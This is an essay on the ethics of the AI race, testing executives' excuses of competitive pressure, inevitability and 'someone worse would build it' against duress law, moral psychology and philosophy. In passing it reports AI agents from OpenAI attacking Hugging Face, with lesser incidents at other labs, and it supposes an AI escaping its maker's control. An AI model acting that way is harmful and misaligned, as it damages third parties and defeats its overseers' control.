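Executives who say that competition forces them to act as they do are using the language of duress. Section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for state legislatures, makes duress a defence to a crime. It covers a person who commits a crime because someone used or threatened unlawful force against him or somebody else, if "a person of reasonable firmness" in his situation could not have resisted. A bank clerk who opens the safe because a robber is pointing a gun at her colleague has this defence.

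Competition between labs falls far short of that test. A rival that releases a better model threatens only a company's revenue, and does so legally. But the moral idea behind the rule still applies outside criminal law. Pressure excuses people when a decent person of ordinary courage would have given in to it, and the worse the harm, the more pressure that takes. We might forgive a dairy owner near bankruptcy for watering his milk, but not for selling milk he thought might be poisonous. Since the executives describe the possible harm from AI as catastrophic, losing customers, or even the whole company, would be very little excuse for it.

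The Code also denies the defence to anyone who "recklessly placed himself in a situation" where duress was probable. Someone who joins a violent gang cannot plead duress when its leader orders him to rob a shop. Lawyers call this prior fault. The person was to blame for getting into the situation, so he cannot use it to excuse what he did there.

Under the Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Anthropic's founders were conscious of the risk, since the company warned about competitive races in 2023. They would reply that the risk was justifiable because the world needed a careful lab at the frontier. So a founder's excuse for racing today depends on whether he was justified in entering the race. If he was wrong to enter, he brought the pressure on himself. A researcher who joined one of the labs last year did much less to create the race,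 so prior fault counts for less against her.

People can also repeat this fault every day they stay. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment (2025)* imagines a company called OpenMind that leads a race to build software copies of human minds, and considers whether competition could justify mistreating one of them. The paper finds this reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling" because companies create the competition they fear when they all act on it, and much of that competition would fade if they all ignored it. As the front runner, OpenMind also has a special burden to avoid feeding a dangerous race. It can't truthfully say that it is following the others, as a company in third place could, although it may fear the company just behind it.

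### How people make peace with harmful work

The Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards do harm. He thought that most people hold back from cruelty because they expect to reproach themselves for it, but that they can silence this reproach without giving up their standards. He called this moral disengagement and described eight forms of it, three of which resemble things AI executives say. People displace responsibility when they attribute their actions to an authority or to outside pressure ("China leaves us no choice"). They diffuse it when they spread it over a group ("the whole industry is doing this"). They also compare themselves with someone worse ("a careless lab would build it instead").

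Spreading responsibility over an industry is tempting because each company can say that it added only a little to the total risk. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, supposes that people regard a 2% chance of human extinction as acceptable for the release of a new model. The same allowance would presumably cover the next release, and every rival's releases too. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than survival after 35 releases.

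Bandura and others found support for parts of the theory. In 1975 he, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson asked college students to punish other people's poor decisions with electric shocks, which were not real. Students chose stronger shocks when they believed the victim would receive the average of several people's choices than when each was solely responsible. Thirty years later Michael Osofsky, Bandura and Philip Zimbardo questioned prison staff in three southern American states and found that members of execution teams disavowed personal responsibility more than guards who took no part in executions. A 2014 review by Gianluca Gini and colleagues combined 27 samples of children and teenagers and found a modest correlation of 0.28 between moral disengagement and aggression.

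None of these studies examined the heads of AI companies. Most are correlational, so they cannot show whether people disengage in order to act or justify their actions to themselves afterwards. A questionnaire can show that someone places responsibility elsewhere, but not whether it belongs there. Such statements can be true, as when an executioner says that a court ordered the execution. Bandura's theory can explain why a chief executive would want to believe the futility claim, but testing that claim requires evidence about rivals, customers and investors.

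People can also deceive themselves without any rival to blame. Bengio writes that for years he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers explanations based on simple incentives somewhat overdone and suggests that optimism and a culture used to extreme risks explain much of what the labs do. It also quotes Musk as saying that even if AI turned out badly, "I’d at least like to be alive to see it happen." A leader who speaks only of competition leaves out this kind of curiosity as a motive.

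### What the defenders reply

Executives accused of talking too much about competition can fairly reply that the pressure exists and somebody has to describe it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment (2026)* reports a game in which two players raced to develop AI and chose between safe and unsafe methods. Their unsafe choices followed the state of the race more than the size of the risk or their own attitudes to risk. So replacing a bold chief executive with a cautious one might change less than critics expect. But the players had to accept the competition as the experimenters set it up, whereas the head of a lab can phone a rival or ask a government to change the rules.

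People who want the rules changed have to explain why. In *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, 1,171 employees of frontier labs wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They cited this pressure in asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier. They could hardly have made that request without describing the pressure, even at the risk of sounding like apologists. The AI researcher David Krueger believes the chief executives mean what they say. According to openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that they are "desperate" for something to step in and defuse the race, but generally do not believe that anything can.

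A person can explain conduct without excusing it, either by still holding people responsible or by withholding judgment. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in the late summer of 2026 and wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He described the pressure as strongly as any executive has, but did not conclude that nobody is answerable. He went to work for METR, an organisation that evaluates how safe the companies' systems are. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas at Austin, explained the race by incentives that "overwhelm moral constraints", but said it was not sure enough of the facts to judge whether rapid development was right or wrong.

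Critics often point out who gains from talk of a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes a passage saying that many prominent people who promote the story of an American race with China "stand to benefit from it directly", through investments and lighter regulation. Zalmanson, in *The Double Language of the AI Race*, observes that AI leaders want the technology kept in the "right hands", and that these are always their own. These are reasons to be suspicious of claims about a race, but a self-serving motive does not make a claim false. The sensible response is to check such claims against evidence that their promoters did not supply.

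Critics have interests as well, though these don't affect whether OpenAI or Anthropic can slow down. In his letter urging researchers to leave the frontier labs, Bengio also tells them that his own nonprofit, LawZero, needs people like them. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work.

### Two trawlers

Suppose Ana and Bo each own a trawler and fish the same stretch of sea, which no country controls. The stock can support a total catch of 100 tonnes a year. Each takes 80 and could take more. Both blame competition and say, truthfully, that the other boat would catch any fish they left. Ana lobbies for a limit of 50 tonnes each, with inspectors on both boats, and Bo pays a lobbyist to block it.

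Ana and Bo have the same poor options at sea, but on land Bo could have supported the limit or at least stayed out of the argument. Instead, he is paying to preserve the competition that he offers as his excuse. What he says about competition is still true, but it no longer excuses him. Ana has a better excuse because she is trying to end the situation that makes her overfish. It does not clear her completely, since she still takes 30 tonnes more than her proposed limit and could sell the boat.

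The case gets harder if the authorities set each boat's limit according to its past catches, as fisheries regulators have often done. Ana then gains by overfishing until the limit arrives, and the limit will keep newcomers out. Bo may honestly believe that inspectors would never board foreign boats and that a limit would bind only people who obey it. So lobbying is some evidence of a person's sincerity, but weaker evidence when she loses nothing by it or makes money from it. Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, suspects that Amodei is in Ana's position. He writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei has consistently called for regulation, but only the kind that gives Anthropic an advantage over its competitors.

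Ana and Bo both complain about competition, which makes the differences between them easy to miss. Three questions make those differences clear, and they apply equally to the head of an AI company.

**Were there alternatives?** Häggström compares Altman, deciding whether to release GPT-5, with a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver can obviously wait, and he at least asks his passengers. A lab can slow down without stopping for good, for example by delaying a release, training a smaller model or moving staff to safety work. Its founders could also have decided not to start it. Even if an executive proves that a permanent halt is impossible, he may still have been able to wait three months. Critics who say "they can" should be equally precise about what the companies could do and what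 they would give up by doing it.

**Did the speaker help to create the pressure?** *Mutually Assured Deregulation (2025)* argues that government officials and AI firms strategically invoke national security to persuade states to minimise rules that might slow their own developers. A company that does this is behaving like Bo. A company can also add to the pressure without lobbying. Amodei says that a leading lab can do the most to pull its rivals towards safer practice, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". By his own account, Anthropic adds to the pressure it describes, and he defends this by arguing that its good example does more to reduce the risk than the added pressure does to increase it.

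One test for deflection is whether the speaker acts as her claim would require. Someone who believes that restraint by one lab is futile should want rules that bind every lab, and should be able to say what her own lab would do once they existed. Someone who argues that a worse developer would take her lab's place should be able to name that developer and be willing to give way to a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares's site applies a similar test to the argument about rival nations, saying that anyone who thought an American and a Chinese superintelligence would both be horrible for the world would at least raise the idea of a treaty. Amodei passes a version of that test because his plan for pacing includes trying to coordinate with China.

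Other cases are less clear. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, thinks that a warning must eventually lead a company to decide what it will do differently. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's shares began trading two months later. Amodei could answer that a lab without capital soon loses its influence over the others, as the futility claim predicts. The proceeds could fund either faster development or a long delay, so the share sale counts against him only if Anthropic spends them on going faster.

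## "It will be built anyway"

An executive would have a strong defence if AGI were going to arrive on the same date whatever their lab did, because a lab that slowed down would then give up money and influence for nothing. Most versions of the inevitability claim are much less definite about the date.

### Eventually, unless governments act, or on schedule

The most modest version of the claim is that someone will build AGI eventually. It requires only that AGI is possible and that, given enough time, somebody will have the means and the desire to build it. This is easy to defend, partly because no delay could ever refute it. For the same reason, it does little to excuse an executive. It would be true whether AGI arrived in 2028 or 2128, and a surgeon can't defend a careless operation by saying that every patient dies eventually. Martin thinks people who believe this version have reason to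 call an indefinite pause impractical, but he says they can still hope that pacing will slow development enough to get safeguards in place first.

Others claim that companies will build AGI unless governments stop them. An executive who holds this view can't consistently tell a legislature that AGI is inevitable, because the legislature is one of the bodies that could prevent it.

A firm's present pace would be irrelevant only under a much stronger claim, that AGI will arrive on roughly the present schedule whatever any one firm does. Suppose lab A is on course to build AGI in January 2029, lab B in July 2029 and lab C in January 2030. If A gives up, AGI arrives about six months later. The delay could be shorter if A's researchers move to B, or longer if B was hurrying only to catch A. If C gives up, the date probably doesn't change. So the claim is more believable from a lagging lab than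 from the leader. Amodei half conceded this when he wrote that other companies would be "nearly as fast". He wants more time for alignment work, so even a few months should matter to him.

Simultaneous inventions are the best historical evidence for the claim about the schedule. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on the same day in February 1876, so without Bell the telephone would have arrived hardly any later. But developing a telephone took only a workshop and an assistant. When a project needs billions of dollars, fewer people can replace someone who drops out.

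Even the claim that advanced AI will eventually be built is a forecast, and people have made similar forecasts for more than a century. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated a general law of acceleration from the growth of coal extraction. In 1909 he predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini also distinguish writers who think a radical transformation is certain, such as the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, from those who think it only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made his forecast conditional on current trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold but that neither was guaranteed.

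Vinge argued in a 1993 paper for NASA that the technology would be built anyway, partly because people would stop at nothing to be first to something so valuable. Fisher and Severini add that believing this creates pressure to build it first. A forecast that makes people race can help bring about what it predicts, which makes it more accurate but a worse excuse for anyone who spread it.

### Technological determinism

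Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises popular AI disaster scenarios as determinist because they understate how much institutions and interests shape a technology's course, though it accepts that physical limits, such as energy supply, constrain any possible future. An executive who calls AGI inevitable need not accept the second part of determinism. He can believe that nobody could prevent AGI but that society is still free to decide what to do with it, which is roughly what Amodei said at Davos.

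Garlock notes in *Contemporary Approaches for the Study of Technology and Society* that academics have devoted much work to discrediting technological determinism. Sally Wyatt of Maastricht University asked why it survives anyway, and in *Technological determinism is dead; Long live technological determinism* (2008) she distinguished four kinds. Companies and governments use justificatory determinism to defend decisions they have already taken, such as redundancies, by saying that technology left them no alternative. Scholars practise descriptive determinism when they identify determinism in other people and reject it, and methodological determinism when they start explaining a society with the technology available to it. Normative determinism is a worry that technology has grown too large and complex for society to control.

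Leaders who call AI inevitable after deciding to build it are justifying their decision. Leonardi and Jackson (2004) similarly observed, in *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, that leaders of companies in upheaval tell public stories that justify the direction they have chosen and often reflect their own motives. When Altman told Musk in 2015 that almost certainly nobody could stop AI, he had no lab to defend. The head of a lab with data centres under construction who says the same thing is defending what he has already done, though the claim may still be true.

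Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, defended a careful form of determinism in a 2015 article. He proposed a mechanism called military–economic adaptationism. People in different societies choose different tools and ways of organising themselves, and some of those choices make a society richer or stronger in war. Societies that refuse them fall behind, then either copy their rivals or lose to them. After enough rounds of competition, nearly every remaining society uses the advantageous technology, although people made choices at every step. The mechanism resembles the trap Scott Alexander called Moloch, applied to whole societies.

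Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms and foreign trade for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and exposed how far the country had fallen behind. The blogger natezsharpe, who argues against inevitability in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, still treats Japan as a warning that a country that holds back alone often just falls behind.

Dafoe also thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they consider. Competition may leave few paths open over centuries and across continents, but many inside one company over two years. So his argument gives good support to the claim that someone will build AGI eventually, but very little to the claim about the schedule, since Japan held out for two hundred years. His mechanism also requires that a technology reward whoever adopts it. An AI system that escaped its maker's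 control would not reward its maker for long, though the reward might last long enough to win the race.

Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, goes much further. In a post called "The future of AI is already written", it argued that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed which technologies people will develop, and in roughly what order. Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, reads the post as saying that people who can't stop automation might as well join in, and replies that people can influence which technologies come first. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the argument denies human agency altogether. He says humanity coordinates badly now but could improve, and a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its technologies. The argument also fits oddly with Mechanize's aim of speeding up automation, because if its founders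 can bring the date forward, other people can presumably push it back.

### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) looked for determinism in the chief executives' prose. He studied Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, published on 23 September 2024 and about a thousand words long, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published the next month and about ten times as long. Both essays describe to a general audience the enormous benefits the two men expect from AI. Barkett used critical discourse analysis, which examines how an author's wording and omissions make a social arrangement look natural. He read each essay closely and then compared them, reasoning that features two rivals share despite their different styles are likely to come partly from their shared position.

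He reports four rhetorical moves in both essays. In one, self-exemption, the writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then imagines a doubled human lifespan and cures for most mental illness. In another, teleological naturalisation, the writer presents AGI as the next stage of a story already under way. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age and puts the Intelligence Age next. He also reduces years of contested and expensive research decisions to three words, "deep learning worked".

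Barkett uses the term "qualified acknowledgment" for admitting a risk and moving straight on to the benefits. Altman, for example, grants that the story will not be entirely positive and adds in the same sentence that the upside is tremendous. "Implicit indispensability" means that the writer makes his company seem necessary without mentioning that it is a business. Neither man discusses revenue, competitors or obligations to investors, and both use "we" sometimes for humanity and sometimes for the firm.

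The evidence for these moves is uneven. To show self-exemption in Altman's essay, Barkett quotes the same sentence about risk, but Altman doesn't disown prophecy in it. Altman's list of ages sounds like destiny, but he says that the path to the next one needs "human will", which suggests that it isn't inevitable. Barkett's main evidence for Amodei is a passage about politics that doesn't claim AGI must arrive. In it, Amodei writes that ordinary moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". A better example came in January 2026, when Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

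Two essays also aren't enough to establish why Altman and Amodei wrote as they did. Barkett suggests that their firms' position pushes them towards this rhetoric. But the two men worked together at OpenAI until 2020 and published within weeks of each other, so a shared background or imitation might explain much of the likeness. Barkett allows that imitation and market pressure may be part of the explanation, and says he has no comparable firm whose leader writes differently. He didn't study readers, so he can't say whether the essays convinced anyone that AGI was inevitable. He also doesn't argue that Altman and Amodei are wrong about AGI, and their forecasts could be correct even if they make a choice sound inevitable.

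Legislators have heard such talk in person. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses, overwhelmingly from the technology industry, gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach found that participants used accounts of AI's past and future to make other approaches to regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), people who fear extinction, people who want to accelerate AI and some of the industry's academic critics also present AI's path as predetermined. Their interests differ too much for commercial self-interest to fully explain this fatalism.

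### Technologies that people have held back

Many inevitability claims assume that if people can build something, somebody soon will. Human reproductive cloning is the clearest exception. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and in 2018 Chinese researchers announced monkeys cloned by a similar method. Almost thirty years after Dolly, no human clone has been verified. natezsharpe lists cloning with four other cases of restraint.

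| Technology | The restraint | How well it held | What made it easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A treaty in force since 1975 bans developing and stockpiling them | The Soviet Union kept a large secret programme | Little commercial value, and armies had more effective weapons |
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | A 1963 treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | The three moved their tests underground, while France and China went on testing in the air for years | Underground tests were a good substitute |
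| Nuclear weapons in orbit | A 1967 treaty | No known breach | Rivals could detect them, and both sides feared accidents |
| Some experiments on recombinant DNA | Scientists paused them, then agreed on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975 | Research resumed under the rules | The pause was short |
| Human reproductive cloning | Many national bans, but no binding global treaty | No verified human clone | Widespread revulsion, and slow results because people take years to grow up |

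These cases refute the general rule, but they are weaker evidence about AGI. As natezsharpe admits, the money and military power at stake in AI may be far greater, and inspectors would find it harder to check compliance because the same chips and data serve both harmless and dangerous systems. Most of the agreements also date from between 1963 and 1975, when the superpowers may have been unusually willing to cooperate. Asilomar, where scientists stopped briefly, agreed on rules and carried on, is a precedent for pacing AGI development, but the case for never building AGI needs a precedent like cloning.

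The governance researcher Matthijs Maas, on his blog criticalmaas, discusses premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways. He thinks they show that technology can develop along more paths than we would naively assume, though he considers the objection that we may learn little from them about the modern world. Dafoe's argument supports that objection, because competition drives the mechanism he describes, and isolated societies faced less of it.

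A norm can also fail because of one person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, although scientists widely opposed such work. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. He needed only a small team, whereas anyone defying a ban on frontier AI today would need a huge number of specialised chips.

### How long a few suppliers can hold it back

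Very few companies control those chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips labs use for training, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest features. Leach quotes Amba Kak and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that almost every AI startup and research lab depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing. Leach concludes that the pursuit of AGI is not inevitable, because it results from the choices of powerful people at a few companies.

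That doesn't quite follow. If five people each find a banknote on the pavement, each is free to leave it, but we can still safely predict that somebody will pick one up. The small number of chip suppliers is better evidence that governments could stop AGI, since a few of them could cut off the chips. It is weaker evidence against the claim about the schedule, because if one frontier lab stopped, the others could still buy chips.

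Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told one of the hearings that Leach studied that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and that no company or country controlled a chokepoint. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that conclusion, since the US government was restricting its exports. A stronger reply is that the chokepoints may not last, because training keeps getting cheaper. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $5.5 million in five years, even if chips got no cheaper. Thousands of organisations could afford that. Limits on a few large firms might therefore delay development by years rather than stop it permanently, although costs would probably fall more slowly if those firms stopped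 paying for the research that reduces them.

Demand is the other major difference from cloning. Martin cites a projection that capital spending on AI will reach as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports a marked increase in efforts that openly aim at superintelligence, with Meta and Alibaba joining specialist startups. It also describes possible military uses, from advanced cyberattacks to coordinated swarms of drones. A ban on frontier AI would disappoint far more people than a ban on cloning does, because it would deprive armies, investors and hospitals of something valuable. Dafoe's mechanism should work best under these conditions, which are good reason to expect that someone will build AGI unless governments cooperate to prevent it.

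Companies have created some of the pressure on the schedule themselves. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who observed that people have the most choice when a technology is new, before investment and habit fix it in place. Anthropic, for example, chose to sign long-term spending commitments with Google and Amazon that make a slower schedule more expensive for it.

AI is also starting to speed up AI research. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If research doubled in speed everywhere, a lab six months behind could reach the leader's present position in three months, so the leader would delay AGI less by withdrawing.

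*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a view on which the first developer to automate AI research would pull further and further ahead. A company with that kind of lead could hold the frontier still for a long time by stopping, because no competitor would be close. Anthropic predicted something similar in an investor pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on in 2023, which said that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A company that expects such a lead can't also say that its own pace makes no difference.

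## "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

An executive can argue that his lab improves the outcome, rather than that it makes no difference. If a careless company would otherwise build the same technology, a careful one might benefit the world by building it first or by setting an example. This argument needs five premises.

1. If this company did not build advanced AI, another would.
2. The other company would do it worse.
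3. By entering, this company does not speed up the race so much that the added danger cancels the gain.
4. It will stay more careful than its rivals while it competes with them.
5. A company may build a dangerous technology if the expected results are better than if it had stayed out.

### A vacancy and a new company

The best-known philosophical version of the argument is a story that the English philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1973 in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a book he wrote with J. J. C. Smart. Smart defended utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and Williams attacked it. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job at a laboratory that researches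 chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such weapons, the older man replies that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

George keeps the zealot out by taking the only post, but opening a new AI lab does not keep anyone out. DeepMind carried on when OpenAI opened in 2015, and both carried on when Anthropic opened in 2021. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were more like a chemist who builds a second weapons laboratory and hopes to finish before the zealot does.

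Employees are closer to George's position. If Anyone Builds It describes how an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger might see things: OpenAI would continue without her, Google would continue without OpenAI, and if she stays she earns a six- or seven-figure salary. But even she may not be keeping a worse person out, because a lab short of talent might well hire both.

The argument is also stronger for an established lab than for a new one. If Anthropic closed, its customers and many of its researchers would move to its rivals, which would soon fill much of the gap. So a company could have a good reason to stay in the race even if its reason for entering was poor.

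Williams warned that philosophers' examples arbitrarily cut off alternatives, and thought this objection might apply particularly to George's case. In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the British philosopher Jonathan Glover pointed out that a scientist who refuses weapons work can look for research that does some good. The person who takes the weapons job instead probably would not have looked for such research, since he does not choose his work for its usefulness. By the same reasoning, we should compare founding a lab with the best alternative the founders had. In 2015, Altman and Musk could have funded safety research or campaigned for regulation without setting out to build AGI themselves.

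### Who counts as worse

OpenAI's founders thought Google was the wrong company to build AGI, but Google was slower than OpenAI to release a chatbot to the public. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but gave outsiders only limited access. Even after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders told staff that they had to move more cautiously than a startup because Google had more reputation to lose. Google opened its own chatbot to the public four months after ChatGPT appeared. In this case, the company the founders feared was more careful than OpenAI, though it was protecting its business as well as the public.

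The founders could answer that they were mainly afraid of one company or one man controlling AGI. Another lab may reduce that danger even if it releases its products less carefully. Anyone who argues that someone worse would build it should therefore say in what respect they would be worse, and why that respect matters most.

The argument also relies on founders to judge whether they are more careful than their rivals. Altman, Musk and Amodei each concluded that the world needed a lab run by someone like himself, and they cannot all be the most careful. A reckless founder who distrusts his rivals will find the argument as persuasive as a prudent one would. Amodei has better evidence than most that his lab is more careful, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's did not. But he writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at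 Anthropic, so the attack shows a difference of degree.

The rival that executives name has also tended to change, from Google in 2015 to China now. They may be sincere, since Chinese labs are far stronger than they were in 2015. But if a new rival always replaces the old one, nothing could count against the argument. The forum post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposes that a lab building AGI only because a less careful lab would do so should say this publicly and name specific, verifiable observations that would make it consider stopping. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely, but a lab that relies on the replacement argument also needs a stopping condition about its rivals.

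### How much racing a careful company can afford to cause

Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a careless company is alone in the field and is building an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company could build the same thing with a 10% chance. If it enters, it finishes first half the time, but both companies hurry, which adds *x* percentage points to the risk whichever of them wins. The total risk is then half of (10 + *x*) plus half of (20 + *x*), or 15 + *x* percent. The risk was 20% before, so entering reduces it only if *x* is below 5.

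The limit moves a good deal when the assumptions change.

| Assumption about the careful company | Total risk if it enters | Entry helps if *x* is below |
|---|---|---|
| It wins half the time and keeps its own risk at 10% | 15% + *x* | 5 points |
| It wins only a fifth of the time | 18% + *x* | 2 points |
| It wins half the time, but competition raises its own risk to 16% | 18% + *x* | 2 points |
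| It wins half the time, and its example lowers its rival's risk to 16% | 13% + *x* | 7 points |

These figures compare founding a lab with doing nothing. If the founders could have cut the careless company's risk to 17% by campaigning for regulation, founding a lab would be the better choice only if *x* were below 2 points.

The case for a second careful entrant is weaker than the case for the first. If three companies are equally likely to win and two of them are careful, the risk is about 13.3%, before counting the effects of hurrying. That is only 1.7 points lower than without the newcomer, which also adds some pressure to hurry. So a later founder needs to believe that the earlier careful company has become careless.

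Nobody knows what *x* is for a real lab, and founders may be tempted to treat a small contribution as no contribution. Glover illustrated this temptation with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The bandits then begin to have moral doubts, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. No bandit has noticeably harmed any one villager, but the villagers have lost their lunch again. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person has done a share of it, even if that share is too small to notice by itself. A lab that shortens the time for safety work by a few weeks should therefore count those weeks as its share of the harm.

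Amodei's September essay suggests a better defence. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, companies that hurried in those years lost little useful research time. The world reached today's models sooner and has as much time as it would have had otherwise to study them before more dangerous ones arrive.

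That helps to defend Anthropic's decision to enter in 2021, though governments and courts might have used the extra years even if alignment researchers could not. It does not help with the present, because Amodei now wants extra time for alignment work. He says that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, as AI starts to speed up research at Anthropic and elsewhere. His account implies that a leading lab adds most to the danger when its models are good enough to speed up research.

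### The race to the top

Amodei's November essay gives the strongest version of the argument for a careful lab, which is that such a company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist. He says Anthropic changes how other companies behave, and he denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. By his account, it publishes safety techniques that other companies can adopt, its responsible practices attract good researchers whom those companies also want, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or misuse.

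This version of the argument does not depend on keeping anyone out of the race, so it avoids the main difference between George and a founder. It also does not require Anthropic to win. In the case above, a careful company that never won could still reduce the total risk, as long as the example it set lowered its rival's risk by more than the extra racing added.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because the companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. It probably works best for practices that candidates can see and rivals can copy at little cost. Delaying a valuable model for six months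 might also impress candidates, but a rival that copied the delay would lose six months of sales.

Some public evidence suggests that AI companies imitate each other's safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government had asked the companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example may be only part of the reason the others published theirs.

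Amodei concedes that a leading lab also speeds up the whole field. So if Anthropic takes credit for its rivals' better practices, it must also accept some of the blame for their faster pace. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy despite many mistakes. He is not a neutral judge of that record. His call for pacing, with government support, suggests that he no longer expects good examples to be enough.

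### What the new labs did to the race

OpenAI clearly made companies release products faster. The success of ChatGPT pushed Google to launch a chatbot it had been in no hurry to release. It is harder to say how much OpenAI sped up the underlying science. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, in 2017, and DeepMind was training large language models before ChatGPT appeared.

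OpenAI also did useful safety research. In 2017 its researchers, including Amodei, published a method with DeepMind for training AI systems on human judgements of which behaviour is better. OpenAI later used a version of that method to make ChatGPT follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The same training was a large part of what made ChatGPT a good product, so the safety research also helped to start the commercial boom.

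Anthropic's effect on the pace has grown with its success. It held back its first model in 2022, but in March 2024 it released Claude 3, whose largest version beat GPT-4 on many standard tests, and by late 2026 it was at or near the front of the field. xAI has the weakest claim to have made the race safer. In 2024 it built a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months, which impressed the rest of the industry. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI released a new version the same week without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for it. The company published one in August, so pressure from competitors' staff may have helped.

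In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher Émile P. Torres accuses people who fear AGI of having done more than anyone else to speed it up. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who considers AGI the biggest risk of the century, invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Hassabis found DeepMind's first big backer, Peter Thiel, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded. Altman has written that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Torres compares such people to someone who drills a hole in a boat and then asks to be captain, and thinks that without them there would probably be no AGI race today.

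People worried about AI's dangers supplied early money and ideas, and several labs would probably have started later, or not at all, without them. But companies might still be racing now, because large technology companies had the chips, the data and a commercial reason to build better language models, whether or not anyone had warned them about extinction.

OpenAI's history also suggests that careful companies may not stay careful. It began in 2015 as a safer alternative to Google, and within six years some of its staff had left to found Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Anthropic may do better because its founders could learn from OpenAI's example. But OpenAI's founders were confident too, and an outsider in 2015 could not have predicted from their intentions how the company would behave once it had investors and rivals.

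### Whether better results are enough

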